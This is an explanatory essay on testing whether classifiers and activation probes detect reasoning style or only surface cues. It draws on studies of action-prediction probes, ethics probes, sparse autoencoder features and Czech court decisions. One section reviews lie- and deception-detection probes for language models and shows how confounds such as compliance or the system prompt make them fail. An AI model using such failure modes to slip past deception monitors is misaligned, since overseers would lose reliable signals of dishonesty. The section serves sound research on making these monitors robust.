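Misleading texts are a harder test than ordinary ones because a probe that relies on familiar wording will often get them wrong. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used them to test probes that predict what an AI assistant needs to do to answer a query. Each probe answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the assistant must fetch outside information, whether it must process the information, for example by calculating or comparing, and whether it must change something in the world, such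 as by making a booking. A prediction is correct only if all three answers are right, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

The training set had 1,600 queries. Half came from groups of eight queries about the same scenario, one for each combination of answers, so that the topic would not predict the label. The others came mostly from existing benchmarks, and some labels were associated with particular benchmarks and query styles.

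Choo and colleagues then tested the probes on 920 ordinary queries and 220 misleading ones. One misleading query mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the assistant must check live data, but the answer is in the query. The table compares the probe for Llama 3.1 8B with three text-only classifiers. One of these uses E5, a network that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

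| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe lost more than 33 points on the misleading queries, so some of its success on ordinary queries probably depended on wording. It still scored about 22 points higher than the best text classifier on the misleading queries. Probes for three other models scored similarly, between 58.2% and 62.3%. The obvious words in these queries pointed to the wrong answer, so this is better evidence than Sahoo and colleagues' result for the claim that a probe can pick up more than surface cues.

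The probe's accuracy varied with the question. When the wording was misleading about whether the assistant had to change something, the probe was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for word counts. But the labels for this question depend on the verbs in the query. "Find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user obviously intends to book one. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting verbs such as "book" and "delete".

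When the misleading words concerned outside information, the probe was right 72.7% of the time and word counts 61.0%. When they concerned processing, the probe was right 67.1% of the time and word counts 44.3%. These labels depend more on what the query means. The probe did better than word counts on both, but it was still wrong in about three cases out of ten.

The way Choo and colleagues selected the misleading queries may also have made them easier for the probe than for the simple text classifiers. GPT-5 wrote the candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 then labeled them without seeing the intended labels and checked them for ambiguity, and the team kept only those that passed. This process could have removed wordings that also mislead language models.

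The results also don't show that Llama uses the information its probe extracts. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four worked examples and prompted it to classify the ordinary queries itself, it got all three answers right only 68.0% of the time. But the comparison is uneven because the probe had 1,600 training examples.

### Lies and the cues that accompany them

Tests of lie-detection probes have shown most clearly how a probe can learn a cue instead of the property it is meant to detect, although these probes don't measure reasoning style. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. They had three language models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They set the role in the *system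 prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. They counted a false answer as a lie even if it matched the character's beliefs, because it contradicted the answer the model gave as an assistant.

On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's system prompt and every false answer followed a character's, so a probe could tell the label from the prompt alone. To remove this difference, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt and recorded the activations again. The equivalent for the judicial opinions would be to put the same judge's name on every text.

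They also built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. For *likelihood*, they gave the model examples in which wrong answers earned points, which made another wrong answer the more likely continuation. For *persona belief*, the system prompt described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but did not tell the model to express the belief. For *compliance*, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer, 13, was in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, was in square ones.

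The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and describes each probe by its training data. An AUROC of 1 means the probe rated every true answer as more truthful than every false one, and 0 means the reverse.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
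| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
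| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, including instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Equalising the system prompt hardly affected the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, as expected, since the prompt could not have revealed the label in its training data either. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, and its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The missing cue may not explain the whole drop, because the true answer is also unlikely and out of character after a flat-earther's prompt, so the shared prompt makes truth conflict with likelihood and compliance.

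Compliance scores such as 0.032 and 0.070 are far worse than guessing. These probes almost always rated the false answer in the right brackets as more truthful than the true answer in the wrong ones. They had probably learned to track whether the model was following instructions, since honest answers usually do. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956 on compliance, but its scores were reversed on the original prompts and on persona belief, so it was no more reliable.

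Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements and on questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For these questions, the true answer was both unlikely and against the instruction, so the probe could not use likelihood or compliance as a substitute for truth. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three conflict datasets are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove these confounds. Its score of 0.976 with the shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained none of those characters.

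Other cues probably affect the probe's scores too. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored close to 1 on all three conflict datasets but only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so likelihood, persona belief and compliance, at least as these datasets measure them, can't fully explain the low score.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for false alarms. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play. The test texts were all honest but resembled deception. They included sarcasm, a game with "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, a translation of such a line, and characters with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant. The probes often labelled these texts deceptive. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to surface cues and framing rather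 than an intent to deceive.

Whether all of these were false alarms depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's mistaken belief as honest, but von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's mistaken belief as a lie. A probe that flagged every false statement would therefore do badly on Gupta's test and well on von Klinski's. The recitals and translations are clearer false alarms, because the model only repeats or translates a line the user supplied. A probe that labels them deceptive is probably responding to the line's content or wording.

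## How can reasoning style itself be tested?

Masking leaves the topic and vocabulary in place, so masked accuracy is only an upper limit on how well reasoning style predicts the label. To test whether a classifier responds to how a judge argues, a researcher has to vary either the argument or the rest of the text while holding the other fixed. She also needs labels that don't depend on who wrote the text.

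### Labels that describe the opinion, not the judge

Each judge in the invented collection has only one label. In a better collection, people would read each opinion and label its reasoning, and the same judge or court could receive either label.

Koref and colleagues tested the reasoning style of two Czech courts. Legal scholars often describe the Supreme Court, which hears civil and criminal cases, as a formalist holdover from communism, and the Supreme Administrative Court, created in 2003, as more open. Four law students, led by a doctoral student, annotated 272 decisions containing 9,183 paragraphs, with at least two people working on each decision. They marked eight types of argument, such as appeals to a law's wording, its purpose or the practical consequences. They also labelled each decision as a whole, because one decisive principle can outweigh many routine references to the text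 of a law.

The annotators' agreement on the overall label was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the types of argument ranged from 0.20 to 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha. It was highest for references to earlier cases and to legal scholarship, where the annotators mainly had to find a citation. For arguments from a law's wording, which are central to formalism, it was 0.54 in one part of the annotation and 0.28 in the other. Masking citations would therefore remove the evidence for the most reliable labels and leave the evidence for some of the least reliable.

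The best classifier scored 83.8% on balanced F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Always predicting "formalist" would score 37.0%. The classifier works in three stages. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, picks out the paragraphs that contain arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B identifies the types of argument. A small neural network then predicts the overall label from the decision's length and statistics about its arguments. This network never receives a judge's name, although a name could still influence how the earlier models classify a paragraph. ModernBERT alone, applied directly to the decisions, scored 82.2%.

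The test set had only 29 decisions. The published recall figures imply that the three-stage classifier got about 25 right on average and ModernBERT about 24, so the difference between them means little. A score of 25 out of 29 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 70% to 95%.

Koref and colleagues kept the proportions of courts and labels nearly the same in the training and test sets. This makes the sets comparable, but it doesn't prevent a classifier from using the court as a cue. The label counts are more reassuring. In the Supreme Court, 116 of 182 decisions were formalist, and in the Supreme Administrative Court, 45 of 90. Someone who knew only the court could do no better than

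$$\frac{116 + 45}{272} \approx 59.2\%$$

which is also the accuracy from calling every decision formalist. A court's template alone therefore can't explain the result.

The classifier may also be relying on other cues. Koref and colleagues do not report masking judges' names or citations, or keeping all of a judge's decisions on the same side of the train-test split. Non-formalist decisions were also more common from 2014 onwards, so the vocabulary of the period could help the classifier identify them. Length is harder to separate from reasoning style, because the annotators counted sparse reasoning and dismissal on formal grounds as signs of formalism, and 43 decisions contained no arguments. A classifier that labels very short decisions "formalist" may be right by this definition without recognising any style of argument.

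Markers can bias annotators too. Someone who knows a court's reputation for formalism may read its decisions as formalist, so researchers should consider masking names and courts before people label the texts.

### Leaving the markers out when building the texts

Researchers who write their own texts can leave out some markers from the start. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) studied five approaches to ethics, namely deontology (which judges actions by rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by consequences), virtue ethics, justice and common-sense morality. Their prompts never named the approach, because a probe could otherwise have succeeded by detecting a word like "utilitarian". For each approach, they trained a linear probe on a language model's activations to predict which of two answers was correct. On Llama 3.3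 70B, accuracy reached 84% for utilitarianism and 95% for virtue ethics.

Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other approaches. The deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue ethics, while the common-sense probe was right 51% of the time on justice, close to guessing. They argue that these uneven results point to separate representations of the approaches, because probes relying on surface cues would have transferred equally well to all of them.

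Each approach had its own question format. The utilitarian prompts described two scenarios and asked which was preferable, while the justice prompts asked whether one scenario was just. A probe could therefore fail on a new approach simply because the format had changed, and some formats are more alike than others.

Further checks by Xu and colleagues support this suspicion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. They conclude that the probes relied partly on wording specific to the benchmark. Adding a probe's direction to the model's activations changed how often the model chose answer A over B, but didn't make its answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues still consider the uneven transfer a robust finding. It may well be robust as a description of how the probes behave, but it doesn't show what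 the probes detect.

### Comparing a style with its rival

The choice of comparison texts matters even when the situation and question stay the same. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, gave three language models moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction, an instruction to reason like a Kantian (a kind of deontologist), or an instruction to reason like a utilitarian. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both kinds of reasoning. The instructions worked well, raising the score for the requested kind of reasoning and lowering the score for the other by a combined 0.75 to 1 point.

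Xu and Sun then tried to get the same effect with steering vectors, which they added to the model's activations while it wrote. They built the Kantian vector from the difference between activations under the Kantian and neutral instructions, and the utilitarian vector in the same way. Both vectors moved both scores by about the same amount. Any two such vectors can be written as

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

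where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an unspecified ethical framework. The "Kantian" vector was therefore mostly an "apply some ethical theory" vector.

The experiment concerns steering in fairly small models, but it is directly relevant to probes. Xu and Sun built some of their vectors by training a linear classifier to separate the Kantian activations from the neutral ones, and its weights pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two groups' averages. A probe trained on formalist opinions and plain case summaries could likewise learn to detect legal argument of any kind, so the researcher should compare formalist opinions with purposive ones instead.

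### Adding markers to texts without the style

A researcher can also add a marker to texts that lack the style, instead of removing it from texts that have it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test features that are supposed to detect reasoning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" if it is more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "so", "wait" and "let".

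Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 20 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly, inserted two or three of them into ordinary web text, and measured its activation again. Between 59% and 94% of the features became significantly more active.

That range includes weak effects. In the 14 combinations that make up the main results, the effect was large for 25% to 65% of the features. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes a small effect more likely to appear by chance. Inserting random words of similar frequency would show how much of the response came from disrupting the text.

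Ma and colleagues tested 196 of the remaining features using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the model wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and reasoning text meant not to. One non-reasoning text, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, began with "Okay", as many written-out solutions do. Gemini 3 Pro produced both kinds of counterexample for every feature, and Ma and colleagues judged none of the 196 to be a genuine reasoning feature.

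A handful of counterexamples shows that a feature isn't a perfect detector of reasoning, but almost no classifier would meet that standard. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case a probe that combines them could detect it even if no single feature does.

The later conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* covers 22 combinations and offers a mathematical explanation. An autoencoder limited to a few features at a time tends to keep simple, stable patterns and drop complicated variation. It would therefore tend to capture stock phrases, which are the same in every solution, rather than the reasoning around them, which varies.

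Masking a marker tests whether it is *necessary* for a prediction, and adding it tests whether it is *sufficient*. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a classifier predicts "formalist" when it finds either Harwell's name or a formalist argument. Masking his name in his own opinions doesn't change the prediction, because the arguments are still there, but adding his name to a purposive opinion does. If the classifier instead requires both the name and the argument, masking the name changes the prediction, but adding it to a purposive opinion doesn't.

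### Swapping markers between classes

A swap gives each text a marker from the wrong class, so the marker and the content point to different labels. *Deneb-Vritra* used swaps to study Laya, a small model that answers questions about a text by choosing from a list of options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. In 951 synthetic questions, the researchers moved every name to another option's description. The released version of Laya chose the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the one with the right description 29.8% of the time.

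The results for a version with further training show why masking alone can mislead.

| Change to the options | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% correct |
| Letters in place of names | 85.3% correct |
| Descriptions deleted | 83.8% correct |
| Names swapped | 58.8% follow the name, 33.1% follow the description |

Masking the names by replacing them with letters lowered the model's score by only 1.1 percentage points, because the model could answer from either the name or the description. Masking alone would not have shown how much the model relied on names when they were present. In most cases where the name and description disagreed, its answer matched the name.

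The same difference appeared when the researchers tried to correct the problem by adding copies of some training questions with changed names. When the new names were letters, numbers or random strings, the model still followed the name in 51.6% of the swapped questions. When the copies attached names to the wrong descriptions, this fell to 6.8%. A likely reason is that training with neutral names teaches a model to answer without a name, but not to ignore one that is present.

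These figures come from one kind of model and from questions that a language model wrote and labelled. An option's name is also normally good evidence about the option, while a judge's name is weaker evidence about the argument in an opinion. The method still carries over easily to judicial opinions. If Crane wrote only purposive opinions, the researcher can swap his name with Harwell's throughout and check whether the predictions follow the names.

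### Changing only the manner of reasoning

All these tests change the markers, but the most direct test of reasoning style changes the reasoning and keeps the topic and format the same. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, an informal report posted on an online forum, describes an attempt at this. The experimenter had Llama 3.2 3B write in five modes of reasoning: linear, analogical, Socratic (proceeding by questions), contrastive and dialectical. The instructions required all the texts to look like the same kind of prose. A classifier then tried to identify the mode from measurements taken inside the model as it wrote, including its attention patterns and the information it stored about earlier tokens.

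The classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a word-count classifier came within two percentage points, so the uniform format had not removed the differences in wording. These differences were clearest in contrastive texts, where word counts identified 95% of the texts, largely from phrases like "in contrast", while the internal measurements identified only 60%.

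The Socratic texts gave the opposite result. The internal measurements identified about 65% of them, word counts 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the texts without labels, 28%. The experimenter believes the model was planning in questions while writing ordinary exposition. The model may also have followed the instruction poorly, since Claude classified 12 of the 18 Socratic texts as linear. If reasoning style is a property of the text, a mode that a careful reader can't find there is hardly a reasoning style.

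A later test used topics that were absent from training. The internal measurements scored 78% and word counts scored 14%, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the measurements captured more than wording. The word-count classifier had mostly memorised its training texts, scoring 86 points higher on them than on the new ones. It was also more complicated than the one that had earlier come within two points of the internal measurements, and the report gives no score for that simpler classifier on new topics. The experimenter had also kept only the most successful fifth of the measurements, which can inflate their score if the texts used for scoring also guided the choice.

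In another check, the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning but the user's message asked for linear reasoning. The classifier couldn't distinguish the resulting texts from ordinary linear ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't just detecting the system prompt. The check doesn't show whether the classifier responds to reasoning or wording, because the texts also read like ordinary linear prose.

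The experiment used one small model and few texts, and it hasn't been independently replicated, so it can't establish much about language models. But the researcher with the judicial opinions could still use its design. She could ask lawyers to write two opinions on each of 100 invented cases, one formalist and one purposive, with the same facts, result, judge's name and opening formula, so that none of these could predict the label. Lawyers would be safer than a language model, because Proebsting and Poliak found that labels were even easier to predict from machine-written sentences than from human-written ones.

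### Tests for the judicial opinions

The table shows what the researcher should expect if her original classifier relies entirely on one cue and is not retrained. "No change" means that its predictions stay the same apart from small effects of editing the text.

| Test | Judges' names | Court formulas | Topic | Manner of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the names | Accuracy falls to about 50% | No change | No change | No change |
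| Mask the formulas | No change | Accuracy falls to about 50% | No change | No change |
| Swap names between the classes | Predictions follow the names | No change | No change | No change |
| Put the formalist court's formula in place of the other court's | No change | Purposive opinions become "formalist" | No change | No change |
| Use new opinions in which the two groups of judges have exchanged topics | No change | No change | Most predictions are wrong | No change |
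| Use one judge's opinions on one topic, half in each style | About 50% correct | About 50% correct | About 50% correct | Accuracy stays high |
| Rewrite the argument in the other style and keep the rest | No change | No change | No change | Predictions follow the argument |

Altakrori and colleagues exchanged topics in this way for newspaper columnists. The test on a single judge requires a collection like the Czech one, where people labelled each decision separately.

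A real classifier will probably use several cues, so a researcher should also combine the tests. Suppose the classifier uses names when they are present and arguments when they aren't. Masking the names leaves its accuracy high, and rewriting only the arguments doesn't change its predictions, because it still has the names. If she does both, the predictions change. Only the combined test shows that the classifier can use the arguments but doesn't when names are present.

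Rewriting an argument also changes its words, so she needs a control in which the same lawyers reword each opinion without changing the argument. If the predictions change for 70 of 100 opinions when the argument is new and for 12 of 100 when only the wording is new, the 58-point difference roughly measures how much the classifier responds to the change of argument.

Some of those 58 points may still come from vocabulary, because it is hard to write a formalist opinion without words like "meaning" and "text". Matching the wording, as Jeong and colleagues did for steps in mathematical solutions, reduces this problem, but opinions that describe an argument in order to reject it are a harder test. A purposive judge might write that the defendant relies on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", and then explain why the purpose of the law matters more. Koref and colleagues told their annotators to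 ignore arguments that the court explicitly rejected, so the defendant's argument would not count towards the label. A classifier that has learned how the judge argues should call this opinion purposive, but one that has learned only the vocabulary will tend to call it formalist.
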